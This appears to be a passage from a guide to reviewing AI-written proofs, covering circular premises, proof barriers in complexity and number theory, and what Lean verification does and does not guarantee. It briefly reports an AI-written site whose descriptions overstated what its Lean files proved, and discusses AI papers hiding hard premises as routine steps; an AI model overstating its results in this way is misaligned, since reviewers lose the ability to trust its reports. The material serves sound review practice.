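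Thomas Stieltjes made nearly this argument in 1885. *The Mertens conjecture* (te Riele, 2015) recounts that he published a two-page note in which he said he had a rigorous proof of the Riemann hypothesis, explaining only that the series for 1/ζ(s) converges whenever the real part of s exceeds 1/2. His letters show that he thought he could prove that M(x)/√x stays between two fixed limits. He never published a proof, and his papers contained tables of M(n) for about 1,400 values of n. Other mathematicians took him seriously anyway. When Jacques Hadamard proved the prime number theorem, he remarked that Stieltjes had stronger results about the zeros, but that his own weaker results might still be of interest because their proofs were simpler.

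### Numerical support for the bound

An agent asked to justify the premise would probably add a table of values of the Mertens function, and these would seem to support it well. OEIS's *A084237* lists M(10,000) as −23, while √10,000 is 100. Hurst calculated that M(10²⁵) is −258,560,632,948, which is only about 8% of √10²⁵ in absolute value.

No such table can confirm the agent's bound, because the constant C is unspecified. If C is large enough, any finite list of values satisfies the bound, even if the Riemann hypothesis is false.

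A definite inequality is easier to test, but the results can still mislead. In 1897 Franz Mertens published a table of M(n) up to 10,000 and called it very probable that |M(x)| < √x for every x above 1. Robert von Sterneck extended the calculations to selected values up to 5 million and proposed a tighter limit of √x/2 for x above 200. He called this an unproved but "extremely probable" law, yet it fails when x is about 7.7 billion.

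Odlyzko and te Riele disproved the Mertens conjecture in 1985 by showing that M(x)/√x rises above 1.06 and falls below −1.009 infinitely often. They found no specific x where this happens, and nobody has found one since. In *Computations of the Mertens Function and Improved Bounds on the Mertens Conjecture*, Hurst (2016) computed every value of M(x) up to 10¹⁶ without finding a counterexample, and extended the proven extremes to about 1.826 and −1.838. Kim and Nguyen showed that the first counterexample is below about e^(1.96 × 10¹⁹), a number with more than eight quintillion digits.

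The 1985 proof explains why the tables were so misleading. If the Riemann hypothesis is true and no zero is repeated, M(x)/√x is approximately a sum of waves in log x, one for each zero of ζ above the real axis. The largest wave is only about 0.18 high, but the heights of all the waves add up to infinity, so M(x)/√x can become large if enough of them peak at once. In the range people can compute, they mostly cancel. According to te Riele's survey, even the 54 largest waves from the first 400 zeros would barely exceed 1 if their peaks coincided, and 70 would reach 1.0787. Odlyzko and te Riele used a then-new algorithm for finding short vectors in lattices to locate a place where the peaks of 70 waves nearly coincide.

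Asking what else the Mertens conjecture would settle gave a warning long before it was disproved. The conjecture implies the Riemann hypothesis and also that no zero is repeated, which most experts believed anyway. But in 1942 Albert Ingham showed that it also requires certain whole-number combinations of the heights of the zeros to add up to exactly zero. Nobody could see why such relations should exist, and searches found none. Most specialists had expected a disproof for decades before it came.

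Calculations do give some information about zeros. *A round of Pintz to celebrate oscillations in sums* (2025) shows that if |M(x)| ≤ √x held up to e^(10¹⁹), there would be no unrepeated zeros with real part above 0.51 and height below e^(10¹⁶). Infinitely many zeros lie outside that range.

Some papers still base a premise on numerical evidence. *Bounds of the Mertens Function* (2020) proposes from such evidence that |M(x)| is less than the square root of log(x!) for x above 1, and offers this as a sufficient condition for the Riemann hypothesis. Since log(x!) is about x log x, this bound is stronger than the agent's, and it does not follow from the hypothesis by Littlewood's argument. It is fair to call the bound a sufficient condition, but calling the result a proof would repeat Stieltjes's mistake.

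### Robin's inequality

Another premise equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis would be much harder to recognise. Let σ(n) be the sum of the numbers that divide n, so that σ(6) = 1 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 12. In 1984 Guy Robin proved that the hypothesis is true if and only if

σ(n) < e^γ · n · log log n for every n ≥ 5041,

where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.57721, and the logarithms are natural. There is no zeta function here and no complex number. Robin's proof that each statement implies the other is substantial, so a reviewer who looked only for a short bridge might let the premise pass.

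The inequality is stated only for n ≥ 5041 because it fails at 5040. Since 5040 = 2⁴ × 3² × 5 × 7, we get σ(5040) = 31 × 13 × 6 × 8 = 19,344, which exceeds the right-hand side, about 19,237, by roughly half a percent. An agent that claimed the inequality for every n ≥ 3 would be using a false premise, and checking a handful of random values would probably miss the error. A better check uses numbers with unusually many small divisors, because Robin showed that if the inequality had any exceptions above 5040, one of them would be a number of that kind.

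Lagarias (2001), in *An Elementary Problem Equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis*, removed even the mysterious constant. Write H(n) for 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that

σ(n) ≤ H(n) + e^(H(n)) · log H(n)

for every n ≥ 1, with equality only at n = 1. At n = 6 the left side is 12 and the right side is about 12.83. Lagarias called this Problem E, which might stand for "easy" or "elementary", and then suggested that H for "hard" would be a better name. A student can understand every symbol. In an AI-written paper the same line could appear as a "routine inequality", supported by a computer check up to some large number. It would look far more innocent than a claim about M(x), which any analytic number theorist would recognise.

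Numerical evidence for these inequalities is especially weak. Lagarias points out that they hold for nearly all n even if the Riemann hypothesis is false, and that any counterexample would be very large and could violate the inequality only by a small margin.

Restating the problem this way can still be worthwhile. *A finite arithmetic form of Robin's inequality* (2026) introduces another inequality and states explicitly that it is equivalent to Robin's, and so to the Riemann hypothesis. It also proves the new inequality for some numbers above 5040, including all the odd ones and all those with at most six different prime factors. This is the right way to publish an equivalence, because the paper's title doesn't imply a proof of the hypothesis and the proved cases don't depend on it.

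### When the premise is known to be true

In November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). It follows that M(x) = O(x^(1/2+ε)) and that Robin's inequality holds for every n above 5040. An agent can now write the same two-page paper and correctly say that the bound is known.

This makes the paper worse. In October 2026 its argument would have been an equivalent-strength reduction, because the bound was an open problem. If the paper now cites the bound as a theorem, and the proof of that theorem uses the Riemann hypothesis, the argument is circular. Its statements are all true and its steps are valid, but it gives no reason to believe the hypothesis beyond the existing proof. If an agent proved the bound without using the hypothesis, the six steps would complete a new proof of the hypothesis,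 possibly one much shorter than Alpöge's.

If the reviewer's base theory includes the Riemann hypothesis, every statement about M(x) that follows from the hypothesis looks like a harmless premise. When the conclusion is already a theorem, the reviewer should use what specialists could prove before that theorem was proved. For the agent's paper, an analytic number theory textbook from 2025 would be a suitable base, provided the reviewer ignores any theorem that begins "assuming the Riemann hypothesis".

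### What to write in the report

The tests lead to four verdicts, and the boundary between the last two is partly a matter of taste. Modularity and the Mertens conjecture were both stronger than the conclusions people drew from them. But modularity had independent support, and deriving Fermat's Last Theorem from it required a hard theorem of Ribet's. The evidence for the Mertens conjecture was a table of computed values, and the proof that it implies the Riemann hypothesis takes less than a page. A reviewer who can't decide between the last two verdicts should choose the more cautious wording and explain what would change the verdict.

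| Verdict | When it applies | Example | What the report should say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | The premise is the conclusion, or the proof offered or cited for it uses the conclusion | The two-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis, if it cites the bound on M(x) as a theorem whose proof uses the hypothesis | Name each claim in the loop, with page numbers. State that the paper gives no independent proof of its conclusion, and ask for a proof of the premise that avoids it. |
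| Equivalent reformulation | Premise and conclusion each follow from the other by standard means, and the paper proves neither | The same paper in October 2026, with the bound as an assumption | Give both derivations and list the facts they use. Ask the author to claim an equivalence in the title and abstract, then judge whether it is new and suggests a method. |
| Conditional on something stronger | The premise implies the conclusion and more, with no known way back | The Riemann hypothesis derived from the Mertens conjecture | Restate the theorem as "if H then C". List what else H would imply and any evidence against it, and describe numerical support as numerical support. |
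| Useful reduction | A new argument connects the conclusion to a premise that people have separate reasons to believe or tools to attack | Ribet's derivation of Fermat's Last Theorem from modularity | Credit the connection as a theorem. Say that the conclusion remains unproved, and name the weakest version of the premise that would be enough. |

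## Using proof barriers to locate a missing idea

A *proof barrier* is a theorem showing that a whole class of methods cannot settle a question. Beltrami's circle is in effect a barrier, because it shows that nobody can prove the parallel postulate from Euclid's other assumptions alone. Mathematicians have since found barriers for several famous problems, and a reviewer can use one without knowing how to solve the problem.

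Suppose a manuscript claims to prove C, but every step the reviewer can see uses only methods that a proof barrier shows cannot prove C. Then either one of the steps is wrong or an unproved premise supplies what those methods lack. The barrier narrows the search for the line at fault. Most barriers come with an artificial world in which the methods still work but C is false, so at least one line of the argument must fail in that world. A correct proof also has such a line, but its author justifies it with a fact that holds in our world and not in the artificial one. That fact is the new idea. If the reviewer finds the line but no such fact behind it, the idea is missing.

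### Relativization

The oldest barrier to settling whether P equals NP comes from a 1975 paper by Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay. Their argument uses an *oracle*, an imaginary device that can tell in one step whether any given string of 0s and 1s belongs to a fixed set.

1. Give every machine the same oracle. P and NP keep their usual meanings, except that a computer may now use the oracle when it solves a problem or checks a solution.
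2. Build a world in which P equals NP. Choose an oracle for one of the hardest problems in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A computer without the oracle could settle any NP problem of this world by trying every possible solution in turn, reusing the same memory and working out the oracle's answers for itself. The whole search is therefore in PSPACE, and an efficient machine can get its result by asking the oracle.
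3. Build a world in which P differs from NP. Start with an empty set of strings. The problem will be to decide, given n, whether the set contains any string of length n. This is in NP, because one question to the oracle confirms such a string. Now take the efficient machines one at a time. For each, pick a length n beyond any string considered so far, and large enough that the machine has no time to ask about all 2ⁿ strings of that length. (In n² steps it can ask at most 100 questions at n = 10, when there are 1,024 strings.) Answer no to all its questions about that length. If the machine concludes that the set contains a string of length n, add none. If it concludes that there is none, add one it never asked about. The machine is wrong either way.
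4. Ask whether the argument under review would change in these two worlds.

An argument *relativizes* if it stays valid when every machine gets the same oracle. Running one machine inside another relativizes, and so does the usual form of *diagonalization*, in which an author goes through a list of all machines and builds a problem that each gets wrong, as in step 3. A relativizing proof that P differs from NP would also work in the first world, where they are equal, so no such proof can exist. The second world, where they differ, likewise rules out a relativizing proof that they are equal.

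A reviewer can therefore ask which line of a manuscript would become false if every machine could consult the same oracle. One claimed proof, for example, relies on the assumption that ruling out each possible solution of a 3SAT problem takes a fixed amount of time. A similar lemma holds in the second world, where a machine has to query the oracle about strings one by one. It fails in the first world, where the oracle can rule out all the possible solutions at once. The author needed to explain why ordinary 3SAT problems resemble the second world, but didn't. An algorithm can exploit a formula's structure instead of checking solutions one by one, as elimination does for XORSAT.

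Oracles can also help assess whether a premise is equivalent to a conclusion. *Relativization Barrier for the Q versus Q' Question* (Pleyer, 2026) studies search problems that always have a solution and whose solutions a computer can check efficiently, such as finding a prime factor. Claim Q is that a computer can solve all of these problems efficiently. Claim Q' is that it can always efficiently find the first bit of a solution.

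Q implies Q'. The natural argument for the converse works only for a fixed number of bits. It finds the first bit, treats the search for the remaining bits as a new problem, and repeats, but Q' gives a separate algorithm for each new problem, and the running times of these algorithms may grow. Pleyer constructed an oracle for which Q' is true and Q is false. With this oracle, a computer can efficiently find any fixed number of bits, but for some problems it cannot efficiently find log² n of them. A manuscript that derives Q from Q' "by standard arguments" must therefore contain a step that doesn't relativize, and the reviewer should ask to see it.

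### Natural proofs

Another approach to P versus NP uses circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. If some NP problem needs circuits whose size grows faster than any polynomial, then P differs from NP. To prove that a function needs large circuits, researchers typically look for a property that it has but no function with small circuits has.

In 1994 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich noticed that most known proofs used a property that a fair share of all functions had and that a computer could check from a function's table of values in time polynomial in the table's length. They called such proofs *natural*.

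One example is the proof from the early 1980s that small circuits of fixed depth cannot compute parity, which is whether the number of 1s in the input is odd. Fixing most of the inputs in a suitable way makes the output of such a circuit constant, but parity still depends on every input left free. The proof therefore uses the property that a function never becomes constant while a certain number of inputs are free. Almost every random function has this property. A computer can check for it by trying all 3ⁿ ways of setting each of the n inputs to 0, setting it to 1 or leaving it free. For ten inputs, that is 59,049 ways, compared with 1,024 entries in the function's truth table.

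The barrier comes from cryptography. A *pseudorandom function* has a small circuit with a secret key built in, and without the key nobody can feasibly tell it from a function chosen at random. Suppose no function with polynomial-size circuits had a certain natural property. Pseudorandom functions would then never have the property, while random functions would have it fairly often, so checking for it would tell the two apart. Therefore, if sufficiently strong pseudorandom functions exist, no natural proof can show that a problem needs circuits of more than polynomial size.

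The generators have to be very strong, because the check takes time exponential in n. Razborov and Rudich assumed that some generators with an m-bit key resist every attack taking less than about 2^(m^ε) steps, for some fixed ε > 0. If the key is made much longer than n, the check takes fewer steps than this bound, so the generators resist it too.

When a manuscript claims a large lower bound on circuits, the reviewer should write down the property of functions that the proof uses. If a random function would have this property, and a computer could check it efficiently from the function's table of values, then the argument also implies a way to break every pseudorandom function that small circuits can compute. If any such function is secure, as cryptographers assume, the error is in the step claiming that no function computed by small circuits has the property.

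### Algebrization

In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Lance Fortnow and others, proved that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems for which an all-powerful but untrusted prover can convince an efficient verifier of the right answer by answering its questions. The proof turns logical formulas into polynomials, so "x and y" becomes xy and "not x" becomes 1 − x. The verifier evaluates the polynomials at numbers other than 0 and 1, which catches a lying prover with high probability. An oracle answers questions only about strings of 0s and 1s, so this trick does not work on it and the proof does not relativize.

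The theorem that IP = PSPACE is even false relative to some oracles. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) describes a new example, found by Adam Bouland and four colleagues. Without an oracle, IP contains every problem that a quantum computer can solve efficiently, because IP equals PSPACE and PSPACE contains all of these problems, but relative to their oracle some of them are outside IP.

In 2008, Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson extended the barrier to cover the new technique by letting machines also query a low-degree polynomial that agrees with the oracle on 0s and 1s. For example, if the oracle returns 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1, and 0 otherwise, the polynomial x + y − 2xy agrees with it, and its value at x = 2, y = 3 is −7. The formal definition uses arithmetic in a finite field and gives the polynomial to only one of the two classes being compared. Shamir's theorem still holds under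 this change, so it *algebrizes*. But Aaronson and Wigderson showed that no algebrizing argument can settle whether P equals NP.

If a manuscript on P and NP turns formulas into polynomials, the reviewer should check whether the proof uses any property of the polynomials besides their low degree and their values at chosen points. If it doesn't, the polynomials are unlikely to be the new idea, even if the introduction emphasizes them.

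### The parity problem

Number theory has a barrier that a reader can check with a short calculation. A *sieve* estimates how many primes a set of numbers contains from counts of its members divisible by each whole number d up to some limit. Atle Selberg found that these counts cannot distinguish numbers with an odd number of prime factors from those with an even number.

The *Liouville function* λ(n) is 1 if n has an even number of prime factors, counting repeated factors, and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, λ(12) = −1 because 12 = 2 × 2 × 3. If we give each number n the weight 1 + λ(n), every weight is 2 or 0, and every prime has weight 0.

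| Numbers up to 1,000,000 | Count | Total weight |
|---|---:|---:|
| All | 1,000,000 | 999,470 |
| Multiples of 10 | 100,000 | 99,712 |
| Multiples of 100 | 10,000 | 9,906 |
| Multiples of 1,000 | 1,000 | 986 |
| Primes | 78,498 | 0 |

The first four rows nearly agree because λ(dm) = λ(d)λ(m). The total weight of the multiples of d up to x is therefore their number plus λ(d) times the sum of λ(m) for m up to x/d. That sum is small compared with x/d because its positive and negative terms almost cancel. For d = 1,000 the sum is −14, so the total weight is 1,000 − 14 = 986. The cancellation holds for every d, as long as x/d is large, and it is equivalent to the prime number theorem.

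A sieve has to tolerate small errors in its data anyway, because the number of multiples of 7 up to a million is only roughly a seventh of a million. An argument that used only these totals to prove that there are many primes would therefore also prove that the primes have a large total weight, which is false because their total weight is zero.

The parity problem limits how close a sieve alone can get to Goldbach's conjecture. Chen Jingrun proved in 1973 that every sufficiently large even number is the sum of a prime and a number with at most two prime factors. A slightly better sieve would not reduce "at most two" to one, because sieves alone cannot distinguish numbers with an odd number of prime factors from numbers with an even number.

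To test a manuscript, a reviewer can replace every count in it with a sum of the weights 1 + λ(n), where λ is the Liouville function, and look for the first line that fails. This also works for twin primes. In that case the sieve uses the divisibility of n and n + 2 together, which amounts to counting in arithmetic progressions, and λ also averages close to zero over those. The weights therefore hardly change the sieve's data, but every pair in which n is prime now has weight zero.

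In a correct proof, the line that fails for the weights 1 + λ(n) shows where the author went beyond the sieve. In the late 1990s John Friedlander and Henryk Iwaniec proved that infinitely many primes have the form a² + b⁴. They added an estimate for sums over products mn, in which m and n can each have their own sign. The weights 1 + λ(n) do not satisfy that estimate, because choosing the signs λ(m) and λ(n) cancels the factor λ(mn) and leaves a large sum. Proving the estimate for numbers of the form a² + b⁴ was the hard part. An AI-written paper that got the same result from a "routine" estimate of this type would have assumed the hard part as a premise.

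### Where barriers mislead

A barrier covers only its stated class of methods, and a method's name is a poor guide to whether it belongs to that class. For example, *On Positive Computation* (2026) cites a theorem of Dexter Kozen that if P differs from NP, some diagonalization proves it, even though people often summarise the result of Baker, Gill and Solovay as "diagonalization cannot prove that P differs from NP".

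Kozen's notion of diagonalization is weak. The author lists the problems in P in any computable way and has to show only that the diagonal problem, which differs from every problem on the list, is in NP. In the usual, stronger form, the author first shows that the whole list is in NP. The weak form leaves room for a step that does not relativize, and the hard part becomes showing that the diagonal problem is in NP. So a reviewer who sees the word "diagonalization" should look for a non-relativizing step before rejecting the paper.

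A proof that doesn't discuss a barrier isn't necessarily faulty either. Moshkovitz had complained of this omission in OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. By late October she had studied the proof with several colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who made the conjecture. The proof had a new idea, which its readers had to find for themselves. In the abstract of her lecture (Aaronson 2026, *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*), she identifies it as a new code construction, which she calls "Hadamard with a noise test".

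Some barriers are also conditional results. The natural proofs barrier depends on a cryptographic assumption, and recent algorithms have overturned other beliefs about hard problems. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables n. Aaronson puts its algorithm's running time at roughly exp(n/√log n). This is far slower than 2^(n^ε) for any ε below 1, so it does not contradict the assumption of Razborov and Rudich. A much faster algorithm for breaking pseudorandom functions would contradict it, and reviewers would then have to stop using the barrier.

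A proof that avoids the known barriers can still be wrong. A non-relativizing step can be false, and Deolalikar's claim would have failed on XORSAT whatever readers had decided about the barriers. Authors can also describe a paper in a way that makes the barriers hard to apply. Mintpath's *p-neq-np-lean* is a Lean project that claims to prove P ≠ NP by showing that finding a closed route through every point of a network requires exponentially large circuits. It uses terms such as "recursive funnel magnification" and "signature rigidity", and it assumes two axioms, which it describes as classical results with published proofs. A reviewer who cannot tell whether signature rigidity is a natural property can still read the two axioms and check whether they supply the bound on circuits.

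### How the proofs of VP ≠ VNP fit the known barriers

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs that settle an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant proposed in 1979. These proofs are a good test of how to use barriers because Lean has checked them, so nobody needs a barrier to decide whether they are right.

The conjecture compares two functions of a square matrix. For a matrix with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the *permanent* is ad + bc. For larger matrices, both functions add up all the products that take one entry from each row and each column, but the determinant gives half of these products a minus sign. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) gives the example of a matrix with rows 1, 2 and 3, 4, whose determinant is −2 and whose permanent is 10.

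VP consists of the polynomials that polynomial-size *algebraic circuits* can compute using only addition, multiplication and constants. The determinant is in VP. VNP also allows sums of exponentially many terms, and the permanent is one of its hardest members. Valiant conjectured that the permanent is not in VP.

According to Aaronson (2026), *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's paper proves that an n × n permanent needs circuits of size at least 2^((log n)^(4/3)), up to a constant in the exponent. OpenAI's paper proves a bound with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds eventually exceed every polynomial, because nᵏ is 2^(k log n), and (log n)^(4/3) and (log n)^(5/4) both grow faster than log n. They are still far below the size of the best known circuits, which is about 2ⁿ.

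Aaronson expects both arguments to get past the natural proofs barrier because each ends in a diagonalization after a difficult compression step. This is plausible because a diagonalization uses the way one particular function disagrees with a list, and need not give an easy test that many random functions pass. According to Fortnow's *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Anthropic's proof splits the problem into two cases using a variant of Volker Strassen's *asymptotic spectrum*, a tool for comparing tensors (tables of numbers in three or more dimensions). The proof handles one case with an argument about the rank of matrices and the other with diagonalization.

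A rank argument on its own would look natural, because most matrices have high rank and a computer can calculate rank quickly. A reviewer who had read only that case would have had good reason to expect another idea in the paper, and should have gone straight to the other case.

But Razborov and Rudich proved their barrier for circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates. A proposed algebraic version would need something like pseudorandom polynomials with small algebraic circuits, and the evidence that these exist is much weaker. So it is unclear how much of a barrier the new proofs had to get past.

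Relativization is even less clear. Aaronson thinks there is probably an explanation of how the arguments get past an algebraic version of that barrier, but writes that he doesn't have it yet. The first person to comment on his post asked whether such a version exists. In a paper without a Lean certificate, this uncertainty would be a reason to check the compression step very carefully.

Neither proof uses Geometric Complexity Theory, the programme that Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni designed to separate the permanent from the determinant with algebraic geometry and representation theory. In 2016 Peter Bürgisser, Christian Ikenmeyer and Greta Panova showed that the simplest version of its strategy could not work. That barrier was real, but it applied only to that strategy, so it would have been wrong to cite it against the November proofs.

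Neither a problem's reputation for difficulty nor even fifty years of failed searches proves that a method cannot work, so neither can substitute for a barrier. On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that the time needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows essentially as n^(9/4). Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writes that he had never expected any lower bound with an exponent above 2 to be much easier than P ≠ NP. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026) discloses that its author had already directed AI models to look for such a bound with the asymptotic spectrum, without success.

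Specialists disagree about how close a proof of P ≠ NP itself now is. Aaronson raised his confidence that P ≠ NP from 95% to 96% and would not rule out a proof within days. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), advised readers not to expect one soon. Varun Kanade of the University of Oxford thinks proving P ≠ NP still requires new methods, according to 张's *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (2026).

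Fortnow is cautious in Computational Complexity because algebraic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary ones. Deciding whether an ordinary circuit of depth 2 ever outputs "true" is as hard as any problem in NP. But deciding whether an algebraic circuit in VP computes a nonzero polynomial is easy with random numbers, because a nonzero polynomial of moderate degree is rarely zero at a random point.

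The new theorem, VP ≠ VNP, is also not known to imply P ≠ NP. Naru News explains that the circuit form of P ≠ NP implies VP ≠ VNP, though for some number systems the proof needs a further conjecture, and that nobody knows how to prove the converse. We should therefore expect AI-written papers that correctly cite VP ≠ VNP as a theorem and then conclude that P ≠ NP. Such a paper must contain a step from algebraic circuits to ordinary computers, which can manipulate the individual bits of a number, and a reviewer should find that step before reading anything else.

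## What a proof assistant's check rules out

If a paper comes with a Lean proof, software has already checked every step, so a reviewer doesn't need to look for a false one. The reviewer still has to find out what the proof assumes. This is much easier in Lean than in prose, but Lean accepts an argument that assumes its own conclusion, as long as the theorem's statement includes that assumption.

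### How the kernel checks a proof

Every expression in Lean has a *type*. The number 2 has type ℕ, the natural numbers. A statement such as 2 = 2 is also a type, and the expressions that have this type, called its *terms*, are its proofs. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. If Lean's logic is consistent, a false statement has no terms.

```
theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := rfl

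theorem combine (A B : Prop) (f : A → B) (a : A) : B := f a
```

In each line, the statement comes after the last single colon and the proof after `:=`. The term `rfl` proves that something equals itself. In the second theorem, A and B can be any statements, f is a proof that A implies B, and a is a proof of A. The kernel determines that applying f to a gives a proof of B, checks that B matches the theorem's statement, and accepts the proof. Writing `a f` instead would produce an error, because a is not a function.

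People and AI systems rarely write long terms directly. They use *tactics*, commands that search for a term or build it in pieces. A badly written tactic can't get an invalid proof accepted, because the kernel checks the finished term however it was produced.

### Self-reference, gaps and added axioms

Suppose someone has stated Robin's inequality, which is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, in Lean as `Robin` and has proved a theorem, `rh_of_robin`, that derives the hypothesis from it. Here are three bad ways to complete the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

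```
theorem rh1 : RiemannHypothesis := rh1

theorem rh2 : RiemannHypothesis := sorry

axiom robin : Robin
theorem rh3 : RiemannHypothesis := rh_of_robin robin
```

Lean rejects `rh1` because the kernel checks theorems one at a time, and a proof may use only what the kernel has already accepted. When the kernel reaches `rh1`, it has not yet accepted the theorem that the proof uses. An author can still write an induction as a proof that refers to itself, but Lean must first establish that each reference is to a smaller case, and it then rewrites the proof using an induction principle.

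Any theorem that a proof cites must come earlier in the same sequence, with its own proof. The accepted theorems therefore form a dependency graph without loops, however many files they fill. This rules out the kind of loop that citations hid in the calculus textbook's argument for the limit of (sin x)/x.

Lean compiles `rh2` with a warning because its proof uses `sorry`. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) describes `sorry` as a universal proof, since it closes any goal. Internally, Lean turns it into an axiom called `sorryAx`. The warning is easy to miss because it applies only to `rh2`. If a later theorem uses `rh2`, the editor displays its usual mark for a proved theorem, according to *Validating a Lean Proof* in the Lean Language Reference.

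The last attempt compiles without any warning, because Lean allows authors to declare axioms.

The command `#print axioms` exposes both `rh2` and `rh3`. It lists every axiom behind a theorem, including any that enter through the theorems it depends on. The list for `rh2` contains `sorryAx`, and the list for `rh3` contains `robin`. An ordinary theorem shows at most three names:

- `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other.
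- `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat related objects as one. Mathlib uses it to build the real numbers, where two sequences of fractions that close in on the same value give the same number.
- `Classical.choice` picks an object from any type that has at least one. Together with the other two, it implies that every statement is either true or false.

Ordinary mathematics routinely uses principles like these, and none of them is about primes or zeta functions. Any other name on the list is a premise, so the reviewer should add it to the premise record and test its strength. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) accepted that an author might need an axiom for an important earlier result that is too hard to formalise, but thought that each such axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust". The two axioms in Mintpath's claimed proof that P ≠ NP would appear on this list even if the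 project's description had left them out.

The list of axioms can also change between Lean releases, even if the proof stays the same. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* gives a one-line theorem about even numbers for which Lean 4.35.0 prints two of the standard axioms and Lean 4.36.0 prints all three, because the newer release finds a different proof of a background fact. The change is harmless, but a reviewer should record which release produced the list.

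### A conditional result passes

Now move Robin's inequality from an axiom into the statement.

```
theorem main (h : Robin) : RiemannHypothesis := rh_of_robin h
```

Lean accepts this, and `#print axioms main` shows only the three standard axioms, as it should. The theorem, that Robin's inequality implies the Riemann hypothesis, is true, and the kernel has checked a function that turns a proof of the inequality into a proof of the hypothesis. An extreme case also passes.

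```
theorem circle (A : Prop) (h : A) : A := h
```

Lean reports that this theorem does not depend on any axioms, even though the argument for it is completely circular.

A proof assistant's check certifies that the conclusion follows from the hypotheses in the statement, but it doesn't compare the difficulty of the conclusion with that of the hypotheses. Lean's axioms are strong enough for nearly all of mathematics, which makes them a poor base theory for comparing the strength of statements. Any two proved theorems are equivalent in Lean, and the axiom `propext` makes equivalent propositions equal.

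*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (nasqret, 2026) describes a separate check of the final stage of the proof that Alpöge found with Claude. That stage assumes an upper bound on a certain weighted sum over the primes at every point from Y to Y^(3/2), for arbitrarily large Y. It then derives the hypothesis from that assumption, and two kernels accepted the derivation.

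But the Riemann hypothesis implies such a limit too, because it confines the sum to a band whose width grows like the square root. The final stage by itself is therefore an equivalent-strength reduction, and nearly all the difficulty is in the estimate it assumes. The kernels also accepted the complete proof, in which the estimate is proved rather than assumed. A reader can tell these two results apart by reading their statements, but not from Lean's acceptance alone.

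### Buzzard's four questions

In November 2026, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, set out what to ask when someone says Lean has checked a proof. His post, Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), was partly a response to OpenAI's October release.

1. *Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?* Only a person can settle this, by reading the statement and the definitions under it. Buzzard notes that around 38 of OpenAI's 290 theorems with Lean code don't even state the paper's main theorem there.
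2. *Does the code compile?* The command `lake build` answers this, given a large enough computer. Buzzard ran out of memory on Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and needed a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. He also used a *sandbox*, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer, because compiling Lean code can run arbitrary commands.
3. *Does the code prove the theorem as stated?* The tools here are `#print axioms` and a program called comparator.
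4. *Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?* Running the proof through other kernels is the best test. Recent versions of Lean include several, and `lake check --paranoid` runs them all.

The amount of reading needed to answer the first question varies widely. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions that are not in Mathlib. The definitions for the classification of finite simple groups take about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones.

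Artificial Wasteland, a site written by an AI model, applied the four questions to 26 of its own Lean files. Six kernels accepted all of the files after two that no longer compiled were repaired, but thirteen descriptions on the site overstated what the files proved. The sample is small and the proofs are simple, but the problems were where Buzzard would have told a reviewer to look first.

### How comparator matches a theorem to its statement

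The Lean Language Reference puts unreviewed AI proofs in the same category as proofs written to mislead, and recommends comparator for anything in that category. The idea is that the reviewer, not the author, should write the theorem statement. Lean's *Comparator* describes the procedure.

1. The reviewer writes a *challenge* file that contains the statement, with `sorry` as its proof, and imports only trusted libraries.
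2. The author supplies a *solution* file with the same theorem and a real proof.
3. Comparator builds both files in a sandbox and exports the results as plain data, which can't run any commands.
4. It checks that the two statements agree, along with every definition they use.
5. It checks that the proof uses only the axioms on the reviewer's list.
6. It runs the exported proof through the kernel.

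If the challenge is `theorem main : RiemannHypothesis`, a solution that adds the hypothesis `(h : Robin)` fails the fourth step because its statement is different. A solution that keeps the theorem's wording but redefines the zeta function also fails the fourth step. A solution that adds Robin's inequality as an axiom fails the fifth.

The guarantee is only as good as the challenge file. Comparator's own documentation describes a challenge that leaves a blank for the author to fill in:

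```
def Answer : Prop := sorry
theorem challenge : RiemannHypothesis ↔ Answer := sorry
```

The reviewer wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, so `Answer` should be `True` or `False`. But an author can define `Answer` as `RiemannHypothesis` and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. Comparator accepts this circular answer, so its documentation calls for an additional check, possibly by a person, whenever a challenge leaves a definition like `Answer` for the author to fill in.

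### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge released his proof on 20 November 2026 as 175,187 Lean files with about 17 million lines of code. There was no ordinary paper in English (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof and said it met all four of Buzzard's criteria.

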